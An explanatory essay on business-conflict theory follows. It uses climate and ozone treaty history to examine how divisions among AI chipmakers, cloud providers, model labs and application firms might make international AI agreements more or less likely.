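# Divisions within the AI industry as a predictor of international agreements

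## The claim and the firms it concerns

Business-conflict theory is the view that firms affected by the same rule often want different things, and that their conflicts shape what governments can agree on. It comes from international political economy, the study of how states and markets affect each other. Suppose several governments propose a treaty that would cap the size of the largest AI training runs and let inspectors into data centers. If the whole industry fights the treaty, every company tells ministers that the rule is unworkable and will hand the market to foreign firms, and nobody with the technical standing to contradict this does so. If half the industry fights the treaty and the other half wants it, ministers can check what one group's engineers say against what the other's say, and a government inclined to sign has the support of companies that have money and provide jobs.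 The treaty may still fail, but governments have more freedom to agree to it than they would if the industry were united against it.

A split here means a lasting difference in what groups of firms want from a rule, one that comes from how they earn money or what they believe. Rivalry alone doesn't count, because two companies can compete for the same customers and still want the same thing from a treaty.

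### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1980s Jeffry Frieden and Helen Milner, two scholars of trade policy, explained swings between free trade and protection by looking at which industries stood to gain from each. During the 1990s other political scientists extended this approach to foreign policy in general. Ronald Cox collected much of their work in *Business and the State in International Relations* (1996), with chapters on the machine tool industry, American trade policy toward the Soviet Union and the Latin American debt crisis. A chapter on the Vietnam War traced firms' opposing positions on the war mainly to its effects on their sectors. The contributors all complained that other scholars credited state officials with too much independence and organized business groups with too little influence.

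David Skidmore's article *The Business of International Politics* (1995) belongs to the same line of work. So does a chapter in Cox's volume by Gregory Nowell, who had earlier written *Mercantile states and the world oil cartel, 1900-1939* (1994). In another chapter, *Business conflict and theories of the state*, Skidmore-Hess argued that the model was valuable because it paid close attention to tensions among capitalists, which the main Marxist and pluralist theories of the state handled less well. Skidmore-Hess added that scholars had used the model mostly to study particular policies and had said less about the nature of the state.

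These early studies mostly concerned the US government. A treaty is harder, because several governments have to want compatible things at the same time. Robert Falkner of the London School of Economics applied the model to treaties. *Business conflict and US international environmental policy* (2001) covers ozone, climate and biodiversity, and his book *Business power and conflict in international environmental politics* (2008) covers ozone, climate and genetically modified crops. His chapter on the ozone treaty, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), summarizes the claim: "business conflict creates space for other political actors".

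The reasoning behind that sentence is that a regulation exists to change particular conduct, so it almost never affects all firms equally, as Falkner (2009) points out in *Business and Global Climate Governance*. Regulation burdens some companies, spares others and opens new markets for a few. Falkner expects conflict between firms that operate across borders and firms that sell at home, between technological leaders and laggards in the same industry, and between companies at different points along a supply chain. European supermarkets, for instance, took genetically modified food off their shelves against the wishes of the biotechnology firms and North American farm exporters further up the chain.

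In Falkner's account, large companies work hard to smooth over their differences, and they tend to succeed on issues that affect them all alike. Their interests can also diverge for years without political consequence. The divergence becomes politically important only once firms notice that a rule would treat them differently and build a strategy around that. An industry's unity therefore has to be checked case by case, and it can change within a few years.

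### Two rival views

One competing view holds that states act on their own interests and firms are secondary. Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), argues that the great powers still write the world's regulations because everyone else values access to their large home markets so highly. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), he went further and called agreement among the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends on adjustment cost, meaning what firms must spend or give up to comply with a new rule. If the cost is too high for a great power, it refuses, and no global rule follows.

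Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound, raised climate change as a test. The US government was refusing serious negotiations at the time, yet California and a number of leading businesses were taking on the costs and more or less bargaining across borders without it. This is a fair objection to a theory of global governance in general, but a weaker one to a theory of treaties, since neither California nor a company can ratify a treaty.

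Drezner's theory is also closer to Falkner's than it first appears. Drezner holds that domestic interests drive what the great powers want from regulation, and firms are a large part of those interests. The two theories can therefore be combined: conflict among firms helps to explain what a great power asks for, and bargaining among the great powers explains whether any of them gets it. For AI, this means that no split among companies can substitute for agreement between the United States and China.

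The other rival view is that business as a whole prevails regardless of its internal divisions. Scholars whom Falkner calls structuralists argue that governments need companies' consent for any deep change to the economy, because companies control investment, jobs and innovation. Susan Strange, quoted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), wrote that on many crucial issues markets had become "the masters over the governments of states". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly describes AI as moving economic and, increasingly, political power away from governments, most obviously where companies release ever more powerful products with minimal oversight.

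Falkner accepts that business holds a privileged position, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977, and that it often gets its way. But the stronger claim, that business always wins, does not predict which firms will win when they disagree. From 1995 Shell and BP softened their opposition to climate limits while most American oil and coal firms maintained theirs, and in October 1996 BP's American subsidiary left the industry's main lobbying group. All of these firms were large capitalist enterprises in the same industry.

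### What counts as an agreement, and where firms matter

A substantive agreement on AI is one that obliges states to limit or inspect AI development. Declarations of shared principles and standing channels for talks between officials may be useful, but they do not qualify.

Climate diplomacy shows why a forecast that governments will sign some agreement on AI differs from a forecast of a substantive one. The framework convention of 1992 contained no binding targets or timetables for emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrialized countries to cut theirs by an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Industry was close to united during the first negotiation and visibly divided during the second. Many in the fossil fuel industry would have preferred no treaty in 1992, but industry's unity only kept binding obligations out of it. The state of the AI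 industry therefore probably bears much more on whether an agreement is substantive than on whether governments sign one at all.

Firms can affect a treaty at four stages, and Falkner's account of the climate talks has an example of each.

- **Setting the agenda.** Shortly after governments created their scientific panel on climate change in 1988, more than 40 corporations and business associations formed the Global Climate Coalition. It stressed the uncertainty of the science and demanded full proof before any mandatory limits.
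- **Negotiating.** At a conference in Berlin in 1995 the coalition still opposed specific obligations, but insurers openly supported a strong protocol and other business groups took a middle position. Governments that wanted binding targets could work with the moderates on how to lower the cost. The conference ended with a decision to negotiate specific commitments within two years.
- **Ratifying.** American fossil fuel firms then turned to the Senate. In July 1997, after intense lobbying, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that left developing countries without commitments. The American delegation agreed to the Kyoto targets that December all the same, and in 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol.
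- **Complying.** A signed treaty still depends on what companies choose to build and invest in. Chemical makers could develop substitutes for the substances that the ozone treaty restricted. No company or group of companies had anything comparable to offer in place of fossil fuels.

In Berlin, a few moderate firms were enough to change the negotiators' discussions. The same split had very little effect in Washington, because the firms that still objected had blocking power in the Senate, which is the ability to stop an agreement or make it unworkable by withholding cooperation. Falkner warns against reading the model to mean that divided industries automatically produce treaties, and calls that reading misplaced economic determinism.

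### The AI supply chain

AI reaches its users through four layers of companies. Chipmakers sell processors to cloud providers, cloud providers rent computing power to model developers, and model developers supply the firms that make applications.

**Chips.** Nvidia is by far the largest firm in this layer. It designs processors and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. It competes with AMD and Broadcom in the United States and Huawei in China. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of revenue.

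Nvidia relies heavily on a few very large customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that $60.1 billion of data center revenue came from "hyperscale" buyers, the handful of companies that run the biggest data centers. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, and had nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. It earns money by the volume of hardware it ships, and these commitments bind it to shipping more. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data center processors in China.

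**Cloud.** A cloud provider rents out computing power in its data centers, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are the main American providers. CoreWeave and Nebius are younger companies that specialize in AI, and both were among the first to receive Nvidia's newest system in the autumn of 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run the large Chinese clouds. Cloud providers pay for buildings, power and processors before they collect rent, so they lose money on idle machines.

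AI model developers fall into two groups that make money differently. Closed-model labs sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, secret. The leading ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, charge people and companies for subscriptions and charge software developers by the amount of text a model reads and writes. All three work on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

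Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models. Prominent examples are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Because these companies give away what closed-model labs sell, they have to make money by running the models for customers who would rather not do it themselves, adapting them to clients' needs, or operating another business that benefits from free models.

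**Applications.** Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe build AI into software that offices already pay for, and thousands of smaller companies sell AI tools for a single profession, such as law or medicine. These companies earn money from subscriptions and fees, and models are one of their costs. They can buy access from a closed-model lab or run an open-weight model on rented machines. Many find open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 200,000 companies use the site and it hosts more than 3 million models.

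The layers are tidier on paper than in the market, because several of the biggest firms sit in more than one of them.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own | Google Cloud | Gemini (closed) | Search, office software |
| Microsoft | Designs its own | Azure | Its own, and a stake in OpenAI | Office software, coding tools |
| Amazon | Designs its own | Amazon Web Services | Its own, and a stake in Anthropic | Shopping, voice assistant |
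| Alibaba | Designs its own | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen (many with open weights) | Shopping, office software |
| Nvidia | Main business | Supplies other firms' clouds | Publishes open-weight models | Tools for developers |

Nvidia's position is the oddest. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had already published more than 500 models there, making it the site's largest contributor. This openness suits a chipmaker, since every free model needs a processor to run on. Nvidia also has a defensive motive. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the purchase as a bet on open-source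 AI at a time of rising competition from Nvidia's own major customers.

Overlaps of this kind make it risky to infer what a firm wants from its label. Google might welcome a rule as a closed-model lab but want to avoid it as a cloud provider, and it will bring one position to the negotiators. For any proposed treaty, then, it helps to ask who gains from the rule, counting all the businesses that each firm runs. It matters just as much whose cooperation the rule needs, because a treaty that relies on inspecting data centers can withstand opposition from an application company more easily than from the firms that own the data centers. It also matters which countries the divided firms are in. A dispute among companies in California may give the American government more freedom to act, but it doesn't help the Chinese government, which faces a different set of firms.

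## Why the same rule helps some firms and hurts others

A rule affects a company's profit by raising both its own costs and its competitors' costs. If the competitors find the rule harder to meet, they raise prices or sell less, and some of their customers go elsewhere. A company that gains enough of those customers can make more profit than it did before the rule, despite its higher costs.

Both effects fit into one formula:

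**change in profit = (new share − old share) × market size × margin − adjustment cost**

Share is the company's portion of all sales in its market, and margin is the part of each dollar of sales that the company keeps as profit.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and developers keep 20 percent of that as profit. A leading American lab has 40 percent of the market, a domestic rival has 30 percent and foreign firms have the other 30 percent. A new safety rule costs the leader $1 billion a year. The rival is less prepared and loses 10 points of market share.

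If the rule binds every firm in the world, the leader takes all 10 points. If it binds only American firms, foreign developers' costs do not change, and they take 8 of the 10 points.

| | No rule | Rule binds everyone | Rule binds only American firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's market share | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Profit before adjustment cost | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Adjustment cost | none | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
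| Leader's profit | $8.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Change | | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The leader's engineers do the same work to comply with a national rule as with a treaty. The leader needs 5 extra percentage points of market share to cover the cost of complying, and it gains only 2 under the national rule. It could therefore fight a bill in Congress and still want a treaty with the same wording, so anyone who watched only the fight in Congress would misjudge its position on the treaty.

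The domestic rival opposes both versions because it loses $2 billion under either, on top of its compliance costs. Foreign firms gain $1.6 billion from the national rule at no cost. Under the international rule, they pay to comply and gain no customers, so they have a strong incentive to ask their own governments not to join. Extending the rule abroad therefore wins over the leading American firm but creates opponents in the countries that a treaty needs as signatories.

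AI companies already object that rules would not bind their competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes them asking American officials for lighter regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and citing foreign rivals as the reason. A company in the leader's position would make this argument sincerely, but a company that opposed all rules would make it too, as an excuse. Their positions would differ only when someone proposed an international rule, which the first would support and the second would still oppose.

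The formula holds the size of the market fixed, but a treaty that slowed AI development might shrink it. If the market in the example fell by a tenth, to $90 billion, the leader would gain nothing from the international rule. The formula also leaves out time, although companies usually pay to comply now and gain customers later. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, studied American energy-related companies between 2012 and 2020 and found that those with impatient owners opposed climate policy more. Publicly traded companies opposed it more than similar private ones, and companies with scattered shareholders opposed it more than those with a few large ones. Two labs with the same costs and prospects could therefore disagree about a treaty because one lab's investors will wait longer for their money back.

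### Kennard's study of the 2009 climate bill

The best test of this reasoning concerns American climate legislation. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), asked why some companies lobbied for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman–Markey bill, even though it would have raised their costs. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but later failed in the Senate.

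Two competing aluminum producers, Alcoa and Noranda, took opposite sides on a bill to set a national carbon price. Smelting uses enormous amounts of electricity, and the United States was importing around 60 percent of its primary aluminum, so the bill seemed likely to help foreign smelters. Alcoa campaigned for it anyway. Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa had long-term contracts that supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting with hydroelectric power, while Noranda's single American smelter bought from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

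Kennard begins with a mathematical model. Two firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who weighs the money against a personal view of the right policy and chooses how strict the rule will be. The firms then compete for customers. Each has some amount of what Kennard calls green capital, *F*, which covers any advantage in adjusting, such as newer machinery or cleaner power. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r/F* to the cost of each unit that a firm makes. Firm 1's profit works out as

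(α + *r*γ)² / 9, where γ = 1/*F*₂ − 2/*F*₁

and α stands for the strength of demand. Profit rises with strictness only when γ is positive, which means that firm 1 has more than twice the green capital of firm 2. A slight advantage is not enough. The rule has to cost firm 1 less than half as much per unit as it costs its rival, or the direct expense outweighs the customers it gains.

Foreign competition makes the condition harder to meet. With *M* domestic firms among *N* firms in total, a domestic firm supports a national rule only if its added cost per unit is at most (*M* − 1)/*N* times the average for its domestic rivals. With two domestic firms and no foreign ones, that fraction is one half. It falls to one third if there is also a foreign firm that the rule does not bind. If the rule binds the foreign firm too, all three firms bear added costs and the fraction rises to two thirds. Some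 firms that would oppose a national rule would therefore support an international one, as in the invented example, although here the product's price also adjusts.

Free permits or subsidies meant to buy off the laggard lower its costs, but they also shrink the leader's advantage, so the leader has less reason to lobby for the rule. In some cases the government ends up with a weaker rule than if it had given the laggard nothing.

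For the statistical test, Kennard gathered data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost each firm's competitors, Kennard calculated the share of them located in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. Missing data cut the samples to 531 firms for coal power and 2,722 for coal reserves.

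Firms with high-cost competitors were more likely to lobby for the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure of competitors' costs went with a rise of about 70 percent in the chance of support. Only 0.8 percent of firms supported the bill, so a rise of that size brings the chance to around 1.4 percent. Competitors' costs mattered more than a firm's own, since a firm's own location in a coal area had no statistically significant effect.

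Kennard calls the estimates purely correlational, and location is a rough stand-in for cost. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. After the House vote, manufacturers' share prices did worse than expected on average, though in many industries a minority of firms did better. According to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, and each company's spending tracked the bill's expected effect on its share price. In *Climate exposure drives firm political behavior*, Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer (2026) used earnings call transcripts and lobbying records for more than 11,000 companies to show that firms more exposed to climate policy than others in their industry lobbied more, whether they stood to gain or to lose. Ford and General Motors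 backed support for electric vehicles, while Toyota lobbied to slow emissions standards.

The evidence on foreign trade is much weaker. The link between competitors' costs and support for the bill held steady across most levels of import competition and weakened in the most exposed fifth of industries. It weakened more gradually as exports rose. Both patterns fit the model, but neither is statistically significant. The step that matters most for treaties, from opposing a national rule to supporting an international one, therefore rests more on the mathematics than on the data.

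Kennard found that multinationals that made finished goods were more likely to support the bill than those at earlier stages of production. Kennard argues that a company that buys its parts abroad escapes the rule, while its domestic competitors pay more for their parts. Such a company favors the rule because it is national, and has good reason to resist a treaty that would extend it to foreign suppliers.

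### Assets with no other use

The adjustment costs discussed so far are ones a firm can pay and stay in business. Some firms, though, own assets that a strict enough rule would make worthless. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) builds a theory of climate politics on this kind of loss. Oil fields and cattle farms lose value when governments cut emissions, while coastal property and fisheries lose value when governments don't. Each group of owners tries to protect its assets.

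How hard firms fight a rule depends on whether they can move their money out of the assets it threatens. A bank can sell its oil shares and buy something else within days, but an oil company has its money in reserves, drilling technology and refineries, which are useful only for oil. Colgan and his co-authors use the term "existential politics" for cases where an asset is central to its owner and might be wiped out. Selling a coal mine doesn't end the opposition, because the buyer then has a reason to defend the mine.

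Under the theory, a firm can also change sides. As a carmaker puts more of its money into electric vehicles, a rule that once threatened most of its factories begins to threaten mainly its competitors'. Early policies can also weaken the opponents of later ones by reducing their wealth, and with it their political influence.

Colgan and his co-authors offer illustrations rather than a statistical test. It looks doubtful that the owners of vulnerable property will organize as the damage mounts, which is half of their account, because Baehr and colleagues found that exposure to floods, heat and storms rarely led companies to lobby at all. Researchers at emLab, an environmental economics group in California, found that firms expecting to lose from the Waxman–Markey bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain, so a count of winners and losers will tend to overstate how much help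 the winners give.

How an AI treaty would affect a firm depends largely on what the treaty restricts. A limit on the size of training runs would still let the owner of a data center rent its processors to customers who run existing models. A limit on total computing power would leave some of those processors idle, and they have few uses outside AI. The owner might therefore have little objection to the first limit but strongly oppose the second.

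### Suppliers and customers

Most of the companies that fight climate policy are not heavy polluters. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2020), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, identified more than 80 public coalitions on American climate policy, with over 13,000 members in total. Twenty-seven of the coalitions opposed action, and most of their members did no business in the industries that emit the most or use the most electricity.

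Much of the difference comes from whom a firm buys from and sells to. A carbon price makes aluminum more expensive, which hurts the factories that buy aluminum and the mines that sell bauxite to the smelters. Companies that bought from or sold to heavy emitters were much more likely to join a coalition opposing climate policy. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) attribute 66 percent of all American lobbying on climate policy to this extended coalition of firms, associations and other groups.

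Business-conflict theory expects firms along a supply chain to quarrel, as European supermarkets and biotechnology firms did. But in American climate politics, opposition mostly spread along the supply chain from one industry to the next. Whether firms quarrel with their suppliers or join them in opposition probably depends on whether they can buy elsewhere. Supermarkets could stock food without modified ingredients at little cost, while a maker of concrete pipe cannot do without cement.

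A treaty that restricted frontier models and made access to them more expensive could also divide the companies that build AI into office software or sell it to law firms. A company that depended on a frontier model would pay more and might well join the opposition. A company that could switch to a cheaper model not covered by the treaty would have little reason to get involved, and might benefit from its competitors' higher costs.

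### Hedging against a rule that looks certain

A company that expects the government to act anyway compares a proposed rule with whatever would come instead, rather than with no rule. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, draws on the making of the European Union's carbon market to set out four strategies. Firms that would lose from a rule oppose it while pressure for regulation is low. Once pressure is high, they hedge by backing a mild version of the rule to escape a harsher one. Firms that would gain stay out of the argument until pressure is high, then support the rule.

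Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, found considerable hedging among companies that supported the Waxman–Markey bill. American Electric Power, which generated 84 percent of its electricity from coal, and Duke Energy, which generated nearly 70 percent, both backed it. By then the Supreme Court had cleared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases without Congress, several states were writing their own rules, and many executives had concluded that some federal limit was coming. Duke's chief executive compared the situation to a parade, which a company could try to block or "jump in front of" and claim as its own. Companies like these wanted free permits to cover most of their costs, fought any plan to auction the permits, and stayed in trade associations that were working against the bill.

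Exelon, another supporter, generated over 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants and expected the bill to bring a net gain equal to 36 percent of its operating income. Vormedal and Meckling call support like Exelon's sincere and support like Duke's strategic. They expect strategic supporters to return to opposition quickly once political pressure lifts.

In the invented example, the value of a treaty to the leading lab also depends on what it expects Congress to do. Suppose it becomes convinced that Congress will pass the national rule whatever the lab does. It would then lose $0.6 billion without a treaty and gain $1 billion with one, so the treaty is worth $1.6 billion to it. It would even accept a treaty that left it worse off than today, as long as it lost less than $0.6 billion. German carmakers followed this logic in the 1980s. When Germany began to require catalytic converters,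 they lobbied for the same requirement across Europe. The chemical company DuPont faced possible American limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, which gave it a similar reason to favor international limits.

Expectations can lead companies to hide their support for a rule as well as to support it. For *Breaking ranks* (2025), Drahos interviewed 71 people, including executives and trade association officials, about federal rules on methane leaks from American oil and gas wells. Under President Obama, a few companies said privately that they favored the rules, but the industry looked united against them because no company said so in public. The supporters wanted to keep their influence with the rest of the industry on other issues. Many opponents also feared that a mild first rule would lead to stricter ones. When President Trump moved to repeal the rules, 12 companies publicly supported keeping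 federal regulation. Leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, some of the companies had already paid to do so, and investors were pressing them. Under President Biden, the main trade associations also came to support federal regulation.

An AI industry that looks united against a treaty could therefore contain companies that would quietly accept one. Kennard's model gives another reason to expect this. When the policymaker is hostile to a rule, firms that would gain from it spend almost nothing promoting it, while firms that would lose keep spending to oppose it as a precaution.

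### Belief or interest

The heads of several AI labs have said that their own products could cause a catastrophe, which is hard to explain by market share alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) opens by quoting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization, and Altman's remark that superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

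A lab chief who sincerely believes AI is dangerous can't remove the danger by stopping alone, because the other labs would carry on. *An International Agreement* describes this as a collective action problem, in which each developer would do better if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. A lab chief who thinks this way will resist unilateral limits and favor a rule that binds everyone. The leader in the invented example wants the same thing for the sake of $1 billion a year. A lab's call for an international agreement is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

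There are good reasons to suspect firms' motives. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that large technology companies have strong incentives to describe problems in ways that favor the rules they can most easily satisfy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, and describes the competing labs' general approach to catastrophic risk as dealing with it when they get there. But a lab that sincerely worries about these risks might also cut corners under competitive pressure, so this conduct does not show whether a lab is sincere.

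Leaders can also take their views from other leaders. Lerner and Osgood's *Across the Boards* maps how shared directors link the boards of American public corporations, and argues that boards learn from other firms' choices when they decide how to engage with climate change. The study considers competition as well as learning and social contact, so it doesn't isolate the influence of ideas from that of money. But it suggests that two firms with the same costs could take different positions because different people sit on their boards.

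Staff could push a lab away from its commercial interest too. Drahos found that some oil companies wanted methane rules partly because a better reputation for the industry would help them recruit. AI labs compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. This probably affects what the labs say about regulation, though it might have less effect on what their lobbyists ask for.

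Legal liability fits more easily into the formula. A company that expects lawsuits if its product does harm already faces a cost without any new rule, and a clear standard might reduce that cost. Finnegan and Meckling list fewer fines and less litigation among the long-term benefits of complying with environmental law. For the worst AI disasters, though, the threat of a lawsuit is a poor guide to how labs will behave, because no lab could pay the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, with insurers requiring minimum safety measures. If insurers charged careless labs more, those labs would have higher expenses than their competitors long before any disaster.

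Separating a company's beliefs from its interests requires cases where the two would lead it to take different positions. Vormedal and Meckling use two tests. They compare what a company says with what its assets suggest it should want, and they check whether it says the same thing in every setting. Their method treats support that runs against a company's material interest as strategic, which would misclassify a true believer, but the second test can correct for this. A believer would hold to a costly position in private meetings and under a hostile government, while a company that is hedging supports a rule in public as its trade association works to weaken it, and drops its support when the government changes.

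Some actions would be stronger evidence of a lab's beliefs than any statement. A lab might back a treaty that took away its own lead, or spend heavily on precautions that no customer could see and no competitor had matched. It might keep supporting a rule after it had fallen behind and the rule had begun to favor another firm. A change of leadership can also be informative. By Kennard's account, ExxonMobil denied the threat of climate change until new leadership grudgingly acknowledged it in 2014. The company was still in the oil business afterwards. If a lab reversed its position on a treaty when its chief executive left, while its costs and market share stayed about the same, belief would be a better explanation than commercial interest.

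## How a split in industry can open the way to a treaty

A split in an industry can lead to a treaty in four steps. First, firms in the industry stop presenting a united position. Second, a credible firm tells governments that it could comply with a rule. Third, firms that expect a rule at home press for the same rule abroad, so that foreign competitors bear the cost too. Fourth, those firms end up on the same side as campaigners, who want the treaty for other reasons.

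The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that protects the ozone layer by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. According to Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, the ozone layer is the only planetary system that people have endangered and then moved toward recovery.

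### One voice becomes two

For more than a decade the CFC industry was united against regulation. The opposition was led by DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. As Maxwell and Briscoe recount in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions, and a spokesman said the industry contributed more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs to the American economy. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of companies that made or used CFCs. The threat of regulation soon faded, because new studies predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules.

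In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year the Alliance changed its position and cautiously endorsed mild international controls, something close to a freeze on emissions. Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, dates the change to August 1986 in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). DuPont published its own statement in September.

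Falkner writes that DuPont broke up a united corporate front on its own. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont as more careful, trying to persuade the other members of the Alliance and waiting for the group's announcement before making its own. If they are right, American producers and users moved roughly together, and the real division was between American and European producers. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. European producers accepted limits on world production only at levels that left room for growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

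A split between American and European companies freed the American government to lead the talks, but it gave the British and French governments no similar support at home. Both agreed to the treaty reluctantly and kept slowing European decisions afterwards.

### A producer concedes that substitutes are possible

Governments depended on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Falkner found that negotiators never seriously considered public research programs to look for CFC substitutes. DuPont had spent about $70 million on such research in the late 1970s. According to Parson's summary, DuPont reported in 1979 that several chemicals could work in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. Most people concluded, as DuPont intended, that the search would probably fail.

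DuPont was more hopeful in the statement it circulated on September 26, 1986. It estimated that companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if the market or the government gave them a reason to. Maxwell and Briscoe believe this concession greatly strengthened the case for ending CFC production. Parson gives it less weight. By his account, DuPont had repeated its 1979 findings at an EPA workshop in mid-1986, and officials and campaigners skillfully persuaded people to hear them as good news. He thinks this helped the negotiations only a little.

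Governments went well beyond what the companies had offered. DuPont had agreed to limit the growth of emissions, but the American delegation asked for CFCs to be eliminated. American producers "screamed bloody murder," Parson told Grist, saying they had never accepted even a 50 percent cut. The treaty then required a 50 percent cut in stages. It froze CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them by 20 percent by mid-1994 and by another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

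The industry's new position did not settle the argument in Washington either. Three months before the signing, Benedick (1987), a State Department official, warned in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that federal agencies were deeply divided over what to ask for. DuPont's concession made it harder to call a treaty impossible, but officials who wanted a strong treaty still had to win the argument within their own government.

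### Rules at home, then rules abroad

A purely national rule had already hurt American producers. After the spray can ban, European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and by one estimate DuPont and the other American producers lost 20 percent of the world market. They complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, calls this an important argument in the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol.

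By 1986, another national rule looked likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs after the agency had called them a growing threat. The Alliance joined the case on the EPA's side in March 1985. On May 17, 1986, a judge approved a settlement that gave the EPA until May 1987 to propose rules or explain why it needed none, and until November 1987 to decide. The court later extended both deadlines by several months.

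The settlement left the EPA free to do nothing. But in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation*, two State Department officials, Colson and Kennedy (1987), judged that doing nothing would not survive a court challenge, given what the government had already said about the danger. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, Joe Steed, and the Alliance's director had similarly concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

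DuPont therefore compared a treaty with stricter rules at home. The EPA wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty that halved production was better for DuPont than a quick American ban, and it would bind the Europeans too. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

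Concern about competitors in countries outside the treaty nearly complicated it at the last moment. In September 1987 the American government proposed that the treaty take effect only after every CFC-producing country had approved it. The government said it wanted to protect American companies from producers that might not ratify, but the change would also have let any one producing country hold up the treaty. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1987) criticized the proposal. Firms that want equal terms abroad can push a government toward a treaty, but they can also lead it to hold off until the most reluctant country agrees.

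### Campaigners and companies on the same side

Scholars call an alliance of companies and campaigners "Baptists and bootleggers", after American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to stop selling for a day. In such alliances, the campaigners make a rule respectable, and the companies contribute money and technical knowledge.

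DeSombre (1995) studied 13 American laws that use import restrictions to push other countries into adopting conservation measures in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*. Regulation had already put American companies at a disadvantage, and those that wanted their foreign competitors to face similar rules could work with environmental groups that wanted the rules to cover more of the world. DeSombre's evidence suggests that the laws were more than disguised protection for industry.

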